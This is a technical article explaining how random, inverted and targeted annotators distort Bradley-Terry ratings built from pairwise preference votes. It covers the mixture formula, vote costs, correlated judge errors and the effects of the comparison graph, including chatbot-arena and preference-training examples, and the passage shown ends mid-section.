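# Bad annotators in pairwise preference data: how robust are ratings when annotator reliability is not modelled?

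## Ratings from pairwise comparisons, and the kinds of bad annotator

Pairwise preference data record people's choices between two things, such as which of two compressed photographs looks better, which of two passages is harder to read, or which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The people who make these choices are called annotators. Statistical methods turn the choices into a numerical rating for each item, and the difference between two items' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Engineers use such ratings to evaluate image and video coding, game companies use them to match players, and AI developers use them to rank chatbots and to train language models on human feedback.

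Many votes come from paid workers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some click at random, some misread the instructions, and some want a particular item to win. The simplest way to compute ratings gives every vote the same weight, regardless of how reliable the annotator is.

### Why people compare instead of score

A score can record more detail than a choice between two items, which is a single bit, but annotators use scales differently. One person's 4 is another's 3, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

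Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested direct comparisons against numerical answers on seven Mechanical Turk tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to give either numbers or comparisons, then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparison was faster in all seven tasks and had the lower error in six. When workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, direct comparisons had a 6% error rate and a median time of 98 seconds, against 17% and 181 seconds for numerical answers. For counting spelling mistakes, the error rates were close, at 40% for direct comparisons and 42% for those derived from numbers. Direct comparison had the higher error only in a task on advertising taglines, where there are no right answers and "error" means disagreement between workers.

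Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. The same experts judged the same Chinese paintings by pairwise comparison and by scores from 1 to 5. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The advantage remained when the team equalised the number of judgements. However, comparisons alone can't show how good the paintings are in absolute terms. Fifty masterpieces compared with each other could produce the same votes as fifty bad paintings compared with each other, so the team had to use the scores to anchor the scale.

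The other drawback is the number of pairs, which is n(n−1)/2 for n items. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues had their experts judge 612 of them. According to *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018), international guidelines for video testing recommend at least 15 annotators who each judge every pair, which would mean 74,250 votes for 100 items. Larger projects collect far fewer votes per pair. For *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) collected 12,728 votes from 624 annotators on the reading difficulty of 491 documents. Those documents form 120,295 pairs, so even if no two votes had fallen on the same pair, almost nine in ten pairs would have had no vote. A rating method therefore has to use the judged pairs to infer how the items in the unjudged pairs compare.

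### The Bradley-Terry model and its fit

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Each item i has a rating rᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Two items with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An item rated 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and an item rated 2 higher has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the gap between the ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change them. Analysts usually fix the zero point by making the ratings sum to zero.

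The maximum likelihood ratings are those that make the observed votes most probable. They maximise the sum, over all votes, of the log probability that the winner would beat the loser. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

Nine people compare item A with item B, and six choose A. Nine people compare B with item C, and six choose B. The odds are 2 to 1 in both cases, so the ratings in each pair differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, giving A, B and C ratings of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The model predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

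Suppose nine people now compare A with C, and only six choose A, which is 67% rather than 80%. No set of ratings fits all three pairs exactly, and the best compromise shrinks each gap to about 0.47. The model then predicts that A beats B 61.5% of the time and C 71.8% of the time. Over nine votes on each pair, that gives A 12 wins, which matches its actual total. The new votes on A and C have also changed the gap between A and B, even though the votes on that pair are the same as before. Using votes on one pair to inform the others makes it possible to rate items without comparing every pair, but it also means a bad vote on one pair can affect the ratings of items that were not in it.

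In general, no formula gives the ratings directly, so software computes them by iteration. Zermelo's method works with strengths p = exp(r). Each pass replaces an item's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each term is the number of votes on that pair divided by the sum of the two strengths. If all strengths start at 1, the first update for A is 12 / (9/2 + 9/2) = 1.33, and repeated passes take it to about 1.60, whose logarithm is the 0.47 above. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a general technique for producing such iterations, and *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives a faster iteration that arrives at the same ratings.

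These calculations use only the counts of how often each item beat each other item, without identifying the annotators. This is equal-weight aggregation, and it is the default for the plain Bradley-Terry model.

### When the votes determine the ratings

The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a link between any two items that someone has compared. In the first version of the example, the links A–B and B–C were enough, because C's position relative to A could be worked out through B. Without the votes between B and C, C can't be placed relative to either A or B. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state the general point that the graph must be connected, because if it falls into separate pieces, no amount of data will settle the order of two items in different pieces.

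That isn't quite sufficient, because the direction of the wins matters too. If A wins every vote it takes part in, a higher rating for A always fits the votes better, so its estimated rating goes to infinity. The rating of an item that always loses goes to minus infinity. The same thing can happen to groups. Chen and colleagues give a case with four items in which A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, A has beaten C, and B has beaten D. Raising A and B together and lowering C and D together leaves the votes within each pair as probable as before and makes the votes between the pairs more probable, however far apart the two pairs already are. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same problem in terms of the model's estimated probabilities, some of which are exactly 0 or 1.

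Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite and unique ratings exist if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. A chain from i to j means that i has beaten some item, which has beaten another, and so on until one of them has beaten j. Even the top item must therefore have lost at least one vote.

A common remedy is to add an imaginary opponent that every item beats once and loses to once, usually with a small weight. This guarantees finite ratings, but an undefeated item's rating depends on the weight the analyst picked. A stray vote can have a similar effect. If A beats B in all nine comparisons, the gap between their ratings is infinite, but one careless tenth vote for B reduces it to ln 9, about 2.2.

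### Three kinds of sparsity

Papers in this field often call their data "sparse", and they can mean any of three things.

- Few distinct pairs: only a small share of the possible pairs has any votes. This is a property of the comparison graph, and "sparse graph" will refer to this alone.
- Few votes per pair: each link in the graph rests on one or two opinions, however many links there are.
- Few votes per annotator: each person answers a handful of questions and leaves.

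These can easily vary independently. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues spread 4,000 votes from 100 annotators over 100 items in three ways: one vote on each of 4,000 pairs, ten on each of 400, or twenty on each of 200. The annotators were of mixed quality, right about two thirds of the time on average, and cast an average of 40 votes each in every design. Equal-weight Bradley-Terry put 85% of item pairs in the correct order with the first design, 80% with the second and 75% with the third. The first design gave the best ordering, despite having the fewest votes per pair, because it had by far the most links.

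The third kind can also vary on its own. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, held the number of items at 200 and votes at 25,000 while raising the number of annotators from 500 to 8,000, so the average votes per annotator fell from 50 to about three.

The third kind matters most to anyone who wants to work out which annotators are reliable. If annotators are checked against questions with known answers, someone who guesses will get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, so five votes are nearly useless as a test. The chance of guessing at least 32 out of 40 right, the same proportion, is about 1 in 11,000. The reading-difficulty annotators averaged about 20 votes, with a cap of 40. The larger FaceAge dataset, in which people pick the older of two faces, has about 61 votes per annotator, but its comparison graph is far sparser. Its 250,249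 votes cover at most 0.6% of the possible pairs of its 9,150 faces.

### Bad annotators, and people who merely disagree

A bad annotator shows a pattern of votes that the ratings do not explain. A single wrong vote is not enough to identify one, because under the Bradley-Terry model people sometimes choose the weaker item, most often when the two items are close in rating.

A random annotator, or spammer, votes without regard to the items. Chen and colleagues have in mind people or bots that rush through paid work without looking at the question. Such an annotator is right half the time, however hard the pair is.

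A position-biased annotator always picks the item on the same side, left or right. If the platform randomly assigns items to sides, these votes contain no more information about quality than coin flips. Otherwise, they favour whichever items appear on the preferred side.

An inverting annotator usually picks the worse item. The annotator may be malicious, or may have misread the instructions and keep choosing the easier text when asked for the harder one. These votes are still informative, because anyone who knew about the inversion could flip them to get good data, which wouldn't work with a spammer's votes.

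A targeted voter wants to raise or lower a particular item's rating. Someone with a stake in one chatbot might vote for it whenever they recognise it and answer every other question carefully. Such a person can look quite reliable across all their votes because they distort only that chatbot's rating.

Annotators can also disagree honestly. The appeal of a painting or a chatbot's tone may have no correct answer, unlike a face's age or a text's school reading level. In the tagline task of Shah and colleagues, workers' comparisons disagreed with each other 44% of the time, close to the 50% that pure guessing would produce. It is hard to tell from the votes alone how much of that was carelessness and how much was taste. Any method that treats distance from the majority as a sign of unreliability risks discounting a minority with a consistent view. Equal-weight aggregation avoids this, but it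 blends everyone into a single average rating that may not match anyone's preferences.

### Rankings, ratings and four measures of error

Recovering a ranking means getting the order right. Recovering ratings means getting the gaps right too, which is harder, and Li and colleagues argue that for matching players or measuring picture quality the gaps are what people need. Four measures recur in the experiments:

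- Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 80% accuracy is a tau of 0.6.
- Linear correlation shows how nearly the estimated ratings, plotted against the true ones, fall on a straight line.
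- Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true ratings.

If the true ratings of A, B and C are 0.69, 0 and −0.69 and the estimates are 0.47, 0 and −0.47, then tau, accuracy and correlation are all 1. Only the root-mean-square error, about 0.18, reflects the fact that the estimates are too close together, which lowers A's predicted chance of beating C from 80% to 72%. A method can therefore look immune to bad votes on the first three measures but not on the fourth. The measures can also disagree on real data. In the spelling task of Shah and colleagues, scores and comparisons gave almost the same squared error (0.350 and 0.358), but tau was 0.129 for scores and 0.277 for comparisons.

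Chen and colleagues assumed that sound ratings must take into account who cast each vote, and built a model called Crowd-BT that estimates each annotator's reliability along with the ratings. Five years later, Li and colleagues claimed that a method that chooses pairs carefully can tolerate spammers "to some extent" without modelling the annotators.

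## What random and inverted votes do when every vote counts equally

Ratings that weight every vote equally can tolerate some bad votes. Random votes split about evenly between two items, so they tend to leave the better one ahead. The two items can therefore be in the right order even when the gap between their ratings is badly wrong. The size of the error depends on how many votes are bad, whether they are spread evenly across the items, and whether their errors are independent.

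### The mixture formula

Suppose that faithful annotators, who vote as the Bradley-Terry model describes, choose item A over item B with probability p. A share r of the votes on this pair is random, and a share v is inverted. (The letter r without a subscript stands for this share, not for a rating.) A random vote goes to A half the time. An inverted vote is the opposite of what a faithful annotator would have chosen, so it goes to A with probability 1 − p. The remaining votes, a share of 1 − r − v, are faithful. The probability q that any one vote goes to A is then

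q = (1 − r − v)p + r/2 + v(1 − p),

which simplifies to

q = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2), with c = 1 − r − 2v.

Bad votes shrink an item's margin over 50%. If 20% of votes are random, the margin is multiplied by 0.8, so an item that faithful annotators choose 70% of the time gets 66% of the votes. If 20% are inverted instead, the margin is multiplied by 0.6 and the item gets 62%. An inverted vote reduces the margin twice as much as a random one because it replaces a faithful vote and also cancels another.

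For any single pair, the favourite keeps its lead in expectation as long as c is positive. Random votes alone bring c to 0 only if every vote is random. Inverted votes alone do so when they make up half the total, and beyond that the worse item is expected to win. When some votes are random, fewer inverted votes are needed to bring c to 0. For example, if 40% of votes are random and 30% are inverted, the inverted votes cancel the 30% that are faithful.

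*Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2024) derives the same formula for deliberate flipping. To protect privacy, a survey platform reverses each answer with a known probability, which has the same effect on the totals as an equal share of inverted votes.

### Ratings bunch together

Software that fits the plain Bradley-Terry model treats every vote as faithful, so it calculates the rating gap from q as if q were p. Faithful annotators would split about 88 to 12 on two items whose ratings differ by 2. With 20% random votes, the split is about 80 to 20, which corresponds to a gap of 1.42 under the model. The table gives the gap implied by the votes on a pair, for several true gaps.

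| Bad votes | c | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 | Largest possible gap | Votes needed for near ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No limit | 1× |
| 20% random | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 20% inverted | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 50% random | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 4× |

Very small gaps are multiplied by c, and large ones shrink proportionally more. With 20% random votes, a gap of 4 loses almost half its size. Even an item that every faithful annotator prefers loses half of the random votes, so it can win at most 90% of the total, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or 2.20.

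Because the gaps shrink unevenly, they no longer add up. Take three items A, B and C with true ratings of 2, 0 and −2. With 20% random votes, A appears to be 1.42 above B, and B appears to be 1.42 above C, which would put A 2.83 above C. But the votes between A and C imply a gap of only 2.05. No set of ratings fits all three pairs, however many votes there are. If all three pairs get the same large number of votes, the maximum likelihood ratings are about 1.21, 0 and −1.21, which are in the right order but have a root-mean-square error of 0.64. Without any votes between A and C, the fit would leave them 2.83 apart, so the error also depends on which pairs people compare.

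The misfit can be much harder to notice than the compression. In an example that Xu and colleagues give, neighbouring items differ by ln 2, so the true odds are 2 to 1 between neighbours and 4 to 1 between the top and bottom items. The platform flips a third of the votes. Each neighbouring pair then splits 5 to 4, which in a Bradley-Terry model implies that the top item beats the bottom one 61% of the time. It actually gets 60% of the votes. An analyst would need a great many votes to detect that one-point discrepancy, even though flipping the votes has cut the top item's share from 80% to 60%.

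### The cost in votes

Bad votes also make it harder to tell which of two nearly equal items is better. Suppose faithful annotators choose A 55% of the time. After 400 faithful votes, the standard error of A's share is 2.5 points, so A's expected lead of 5 points over 50% is two standard errors, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 20% of the votes are random, the lead falls to 4 points, and the same accuracy takes 625 votes. It takes about 1,100 votes if 20% are inverted, and 1,600 if half are random.

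The number of votes needed grows as 1/c² because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. This increase matters most for close pairs. When the true gap is as wide as 2, a majority of five votes picks the better item 98.6% of the time if all votes are faithful, and still 94.6% of the time if 20% are random.

The same factor applies to whole rankings. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) shows that the number of votes needed to rank items by their wins is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their average win rates. Evenly spread bad votes multiply that gap by c.

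Some of these extra votes are needed only because we don't know which votes are bad. Someone who could discard the random 20% would need 1.25 times as many votes rather than 1.56, because four fifths of them would still be useful. With half the votes random, they would need 2 times as many rather than 4. Inverted votes, once identified and flipped, would require no extra votes. The theory of Xu and colleagues, in which the platform knows each person's flip rate and weights the votes accordingly, gives the same figures for random votes. The number of votes needed grows as 1 divided by the average of each person's squared c. For a crowd in which 80% have c = 1 and 20% have c = 0, that average is 0.8, whereas the square of the average c is 0.64. On nearly tied pairs, the difference between those two numbers limits how many votes even a perfect estimate of each annotator's reliability could save.

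Similar results hold for training language models. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference votes without first computing separate ratings. If a share ε of the votes is flipped at random, the error bound for the paper's corrected method grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), so the data needed to keep the bound constant grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds that a model can tolerate many flips if the two types of example in its training data are well separated, but needs far more votes if they are less separated.

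### What more votes can't fix

As votes accumulate, A's share of them settles at q. When c is positive, q is on the same side of 50% as p, so the chance of getting the direction wrong falls towards zero. But because q differs from p, the estimated gap settles at the wrong value. With 20% random votes and a true gap of 2, it settles at about 1.42. After 10,000 votes on the pair, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.37 to 1.46, and more votes only narrow it.

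Ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness also produces many votes for the worse item, but those votes carry information about the size of the gaps between items, and the fitted model accounts for them, unlike votes from annotators who weren't looking. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated votes differed from the noiseless answer, purely because the model makes close choices uncertain. The results showed the same trend as without noise, although the authors suspect that more comparisons were needed before it emerged as cleanly.

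Checking a model against fresh votes from the same crowd won't necessarily expose the problem. If 20% of those votes are also random, a model that predicts an 80% win rate for A will look well calibrated, even though attentive people would choose A 88% of the time.

An analyst who knows c can undo the compression by dividing the margin by c: p = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/c. This works well for moderate gaps but is sensitive to errors in c for large ones. For the pair with a true gap of 4, A gets 88.6% of the votes when 20% are random. If the analyst assumes 23% are random, the corrected win probability for A is slightly above 1.

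Estimating c from the votes is difficult because smaller true gaps look much like larger gaps with some bad votes mixed in. *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* (Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya, 2016) discusses this problem for logistic regression, of which the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Wrongly recorded answers pull the estimated coefficients towards zero. If nearly all the true probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which for ratings means gaps of up to 2.2, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and its slope is very hard to separate from the error rate.

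Suppose the true gaps are 1 and 2, and 20% of votes are random. A model with no random votes and gaps of 0.75 and 1.5 predicts nearly the same results. On the wider pair, the two predictions differ by 1.3 percentage points, and that pair would need about 3,600 votes for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Perception researchers have a similar difficulty estimating the lapse rate, which is the share of trials on which someone guesses. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes these estimates as notoriously prone to bias. Pairs with an obvious right answer are the most useful for estimating how often annotators guess, because an attentive annotator would hardly ever get them wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues instead estimate the error rates from a subsample with known true answers, then apply them to the rest of the data.

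### Ranking with a faithful and an adversarial population

*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) works out how many votes it takes to find the best K of n items when some voters are adversarial. Each vote comes from a faithful voter with probability f and otherwise from an adversary. Faithful voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Adversaries reverse its probabilities, so if faithful voters choose A over B 70% of the time, adversaries choose A 30% of the time. This is the mixture formula with no random votes and c = 2f − 1. The pairs are chosen at random, and each gets the same number of votes.

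If f is known, the number of votes needed is proportional to

n log n / ((2f − 1)² Δ²).

Here Δ is the difference in strength (the exponential of the rating) between the Kth item and the next one down, divided by the maximum strength. Apart from constant factors, this many votes is enough for the paper's method, and the paper proves that no method can reliably succeed with fewer. If the bad voters guess instead of reversing their answers, f² replaces (2f − 1)². In both cases the number of votes needed is again multiplied by 1/c².

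Their method divides the margins by c, as above, and computes a first set of scores from the corrected vote shares. It then refines these scores by maximum likelihood using the mixture formula. This requires knowing how many voters are hostile, but not which ones. In simulations with 1,000 items, about 4% of pairs compared and K = 10, the number of votes needed for a 99% success rate followed 1/(2f − 1)² almost perfectly.

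The proof that no method can do much better applies to anonymous votes. In this model, each vote is a separate draw from the two populations, so an annotator's earlier votes can't show whether the next one is hostile. Real annotators each cast many votes, and a method that uses their voting records could need fewer votes than this limit.

When f is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it from patterns in the votes and then apply the same correction. The number of votes sufficient for this is proportional to n log² n / ((2f − 1)⁴ Δ⁴). If 20% of annotators are adversaries, they multiply this bound by 7.7, rather than by 2.8 when f is known. Halving Δ multiplies it by 16 rather than 4. Suh and colleagues conjecture that any procedure that estimates f first will need more votes in this way, but they leave open whether a different approach could avoid it. They didn't test this version, because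 it needed too much storage even for a moderate number of items.

The adversaries in this theory are rather mild. When faithful voters split 55 to 45 on a pair, the adversaries split 45 to 55. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, call this a significantly weaker assumption than their own. In their model, bad voters know the true scores, see the good votes and can coordinate.

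The difference is large for close pairs. With 20% mirror-image adversaries, A's 55% share falls to 53%. If those 20% always choose the worse item, it falls to 44%, and B wins. Every pair with a true gap below about 0.51 would reverse, although votes on other pairs might still preserve the overall ranking. An attacker would need to know the true order to do this, which can be assumed in a theorem but is harder to achieve in practice.

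Rank Centrality also counts all votes equally. Datar and colleagues prove that it fails to converge on the true scores when a fixed share of voters follow even this simple strategy. The theorem guarantees only a minimum error, which is below 0.2% of the scores' overall size even when half the voters are bad. They also show that no algorithm can reliably recover the scores in every case when at least half the voters are bad and free to coordinate.

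### Votes that err in the same direction

The averaging argument depends on mistakes being unrelated. People often make the same mistake for the same reason, and then extra votes repeat it instead of cancelling it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three judges of computer code. Response A is correct but terse, while response B is polished but has a fatal bug. One judge is a coding expert and prefers A to B 62% of the time. The other two are generalists who miss the bug and prefer A only 15% of the time. When their votes are pooled equally, A is preferred 31% of the time, and collecting more votes makes B's lead more certain.

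If the expert is the standard, no mixture of faithful, random and inverted votes could produce this result, because any such mixture would put A's share between 38% and 62%. The generalists are not bad judges in general either, since all three prefer B to C 88% of the time. The pooled ranking is an accurate measure of what this panel likes but a poor guide to which code works.

Chatbot voters may similarly share a taste for certain kinds of formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from a French chatbot arena. It adds differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how accounting for them changes the ranking.

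Shared errors also make a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured them among ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Human crowds may have a higher or lower correlation, but the same calculation applies.

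Estimating reliability doesn't automatically correct for biases that judges share. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a reliability parameter but assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and leaves shared biases to future work.

### Bad votes concentrated on a few items

The shares in the mixture formula are shares of the votes on a particular pair, so a low share of bad votes across the whole dataset offers little protection if those votes are concentrated on a few pairs.

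Suppose 100 equally good chatbots receive 10,000 honest votes, spread evenly, so that each takes part in 200 comparisons and wins about 100. Someone then adds 200 votes for one chatbot against assorted opponents. The added votes are only 2% of the new total, but that chatbot now has about 300 wins out of 400. Its rating rises by about 1.1, the gap that corresponds to a 75% win rate, which puts it well ahead of the other 99. If the 200 added votes had been random and spread over all the chatbots, c would have been 0.98.

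An even smaller share of bad votes can reverse the result for a close pair. If honest voters choose A over B 52% of the time, A loses its lead once about 4% of the votes on that pair come from people who always choose B.

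## How the comparison graph changes the damage

A bad vote on one pair can also shift the ratings of other items, so the damage depends on which pairs people compare. For a fixed number of votes, a sparse graph doesn't contain the damage, even though errors have fewer links to spread along and each link has more honest votes to outweigh them. Among nearly equal items, a flipped vote moves the gap between its own two items by the same amount on average in every connected graph. In a long chain, it also moves many other gaps just as far.

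### Votes as electrical conductors

*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Yanxi Chen, 2023) relates Bradley-Terry ratings to electrical networks. Each item is a junction, and a wire joins each pair of items that has been compared. Every vote on a pair adds p(1 − p) to the conductance of its wire, where p is the probability that the first item beats the second. Resistance is 1 divided by conductance.

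The effective resistance between two items is the voltage difference that drives one unit of current from one to the other through the whole network. With enough votes, it is also the variance of the estimated gap between their ratings.

For nearly equal items, p is about 1/2, so each vote adds a conductance of 1/4, and a link with m votes has a resistance of 4/m. Votes on lopsided pairs add less, about 0.10 if the true gap is 2 and 0.02 if it is 4. As in a circuit, resistances in series add up, so the gap between items at opposite ends of a long route is uncertain. Parallel routes reduce that uncertainty because their conductances add.

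In the same network, flipping one vote from a win for A over B to a loss is like feeding one unit of current in at B and taking it out at A. The resulting voltages closely approximate the changes in the ratings, so the gap between A and B changes by about the effective resistance between them. No other gap changes by more, because no two junctions differ more in voltage than the two where the current enters and leaves.

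### Forty votes on five items

Suppose annotators cast 40 votes on five nearly equal items, split evenly among the pairs they compare. In a chain, they compare each item only with its neighbours, which gives 4 pairs with 10 votes each. In a complete graph, they compare all 10 pairs, with 4 votes each. In a star, they compare one item, the hub, with each of the others, which again gives 4 pairs with 10 votes each.

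| | Chain | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gap, most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average variance over all 10 pairs | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| One flipped vote: change in its own pair's gap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One flipped vote: changes in other gaps | 3 to 5 gaps by 0.4 | 3 gaps by 0.4 | 6 gaps by 0.2 |

Each link in the chain has a resistance of 0.4, so the resistance between the two end items is 1.6. In the complete graph, the direct link between two items has a resistance of 1, but the routes through the other three items reduce the effective resistance to 0.4. The standard error of the rating gap between the chain's end items is 1.26, twice the 0.63 for any pair in the complete graph.

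A flipped vote changes the rating gap between the two items compared by about 0.4 in all three designs. In the chain, every gap that spans the affected link changes by the same amount, because no other comparisons connect the items on either side. A flip at an end link therefore changes four gaps, and a flip at a middle link changes six. In the complete graph, the flipped vote lowers one item by 0.2 and raises the other by 0.2. The six gaps between these two items and the other three change by 0.2, and the three gaps among those other items don't change. Across all five ratings, the root-mean-square change is 0.13 in the complete graph and 0.16 to 0.20 in the chain.

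Random votes shrink all small gaps in the same proportion, whatever the graph. If the chain's end items truly differ by 0.8, the chain puts them in the right order about 74% of the time when all votes are faithful and about 69% when 20% are random. For the same two items, the complete graph drops from about 90% to 84%, a similar loss from a higher starting point.

### Why the average influence of a vote stays the same

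It is no coincidence that the changes of 0.4 match. Foster's theorem, from 1949, says that if you multiply each link's conductance by the effective resistance between its two ends and add up the results, the total is the number of items minus one. *Spectral Sparsification via Bounded-Independence Sampling* (2020) gives the theorem in this form, which allows links to have different weights. If n items are nearly equal and there are N votes, each vote contributes a quarter of its pair's effective resistance to the total. The average influence of a vote on its own pair's gap is therefore

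4(n − 1) / N.

This is 0.4 for five items and 40 votes, and about 0.1 for 100 items and 4,000 votes. The formula is the same for any connected graph.

Flipping one vote shifts the fitted rating difference for that pair by about 0.4 in both graphs, because two effects cancel out. In the complete graph, each pair has only four votes, so flipping one changes that pair's own log-odds by about 1. The fitted difference moves by only 40% of that because it also depends on indirect comparisons through other items. In the chain, flipping one of a pair's ten votes changes the log-odds by only 0.4, and the fitted difference changes by the same amount. Statisticians call this fraction, 40% or 100%, the leverage. *Effective Resistances, Statistical Leverage, and Applications to Linear Equation Solving* (2010) shows that it equals the link's conductance times its effective resistance.

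*Metrized graphs, electrical networks, and Fourier analysis* gives an equivalent statement of Foster's theorem, that the number of links minus the total leverage is the number of independent loops. The chain and the complete graph both have a total leverage of 4, so the chain, with four links, has no loops, and the complete graph, with ten, has six independent loops.

Shah and colleagues found the same division in their error bounds. The best achievable error, averaged over the pairs that people compared, depends only on the number of items and votes. The error in the ratings themselves also depends on the graph. An analyst who checks predictions only on the compared pairs could therefore miss a large error in the rating difference between the two ends of a chain.

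Votes can differ in influence even when the average is the same. Suppose four of the five items get 6 votes on each of their 6 pairs, and the last 4 votes compare the fifth item with one of the others. Flipping a vote among the first four items changes that pair's gap by about 0.33. Flipping a vote on the single link to the fifth item changes that gap by about 1, and shifts the fifth item relative to all the others. The average change over all 40 votes is still 0.4. Bad annotators who vote on pairs at random do average damage, but a targeted voter who can choose pairs would look for such a link.

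### A tree can put two items in the wrong order

So far the items have been nearly equal. When the gaps between items are large, random votes shrink them unevenly, and in a comparison graph without loops (a tree) this can reverse the order of two items.

Suppose four items have true ratings of 4 for A, 3.6 for B, 1.8 for D and 0 for C. People compare only A with C, C with D, and D with B, and 20% of the votes are random. A's lead of 4 over C then appears as 2.05. The two steps of 1.8 from C to D and from D to B each appear as 1.30, so B appears 2.61 above C. The fit therefore puts B 0.56 above A and predicts that A would win 36% of votes against B, although faithful annotators would choose A 60% of the time. Collecting more votes on the same three pairs, with the same share of random votes, would make this wrong order more certain.

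The error cannot be detected from these votes. A tree with n items has n − 1 links, and the ratings have n − 1 gaps to adjust, so the fit reproduces the vote share on every link exactly. The fit would be equally exact if every vote were faithful and the true gaps were smaller.

If people also compare A with B, as often as the other pairs, the four links form a loop. The direct votes put A 0.32 ahead of B, but the route through C and D puts A 0.56 behind. The best compromise correctly puts A ahead, by a little under 0.2. Its predicted vote share is off by about 3 percentage points on each link, and with about 130 votes per link the inconsistency would reach two standard errors. This indicates a problem but doesn't identify which link or annotators caused it.

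A complete graph with the same number of votes on every pair avoids the reversal. As Butler and Whelan note, Bradley-Terry ratings then put the items in order of their total wins. With 20% random votes, A wins 76% of its comparisons with the other three items, and B wins 70%. If the share of random votes is the same on every pair, they pull every item's win rate towards 50% in the same proportion, so they can't change the order.

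Some sparse graphs are safe too. In a star, every item's gap to the hub shrinks by the same formula, so with enough data, evenly spread random votes never reverse the order of two items. If a chain links items in order of quality, the compression is milder than in direct comparisons, because small gaps shrink proportionally less than large ones. But building such a chain requires knowing roughly how good the items are before choosing the pairs.

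*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains why the comparison graph affects ratings even with unlimited votes. When votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit settles on the Bradley-Terry model that is closest to them on average, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Two projects with the same annotators can therefore get different ratings just because they compared different pairs.

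They tested this with simulated preferences that no set of ratings could fit. As the number of votes rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error between the fitted ratings and the predicted compromise fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted win probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences did follow the model.

The problem is worse if the analyst assumes only that the better item is more likely to win and that its chances don't fall as the opponent gets weaker. A mixture of faithful and random votes satisfies these assumptions, although it doesn't satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that under these assumptions a connected graph is not enough to recover all the win probabilities, even with unlimited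 votes on every link.

In the extreme case they study, the better item wins with the same probability in every pair. If A and B have each beaten C, those votes don't show which of the two is better. Their lower bound on the error grows with the size of the largest set of items in which no two have been compared. If the graph is fixed, assigning items to its positions at random can reduce the error, which then depends only on how many opponents each position has.

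### Four thousand votes, spread three ways

Chen and colleagues directly tested sparse graphs with unreliable annotators in the simulation that spread 4,000 votes over 100 items in three ways. The table compares the share of item pairs put in the right order by equal-weight Bradley-Terry and by Crowd-BT, their model of annotator reliability. Both methods used the imaginary opponent that keeps ratings finite, at the smallest weight tested (0.1).

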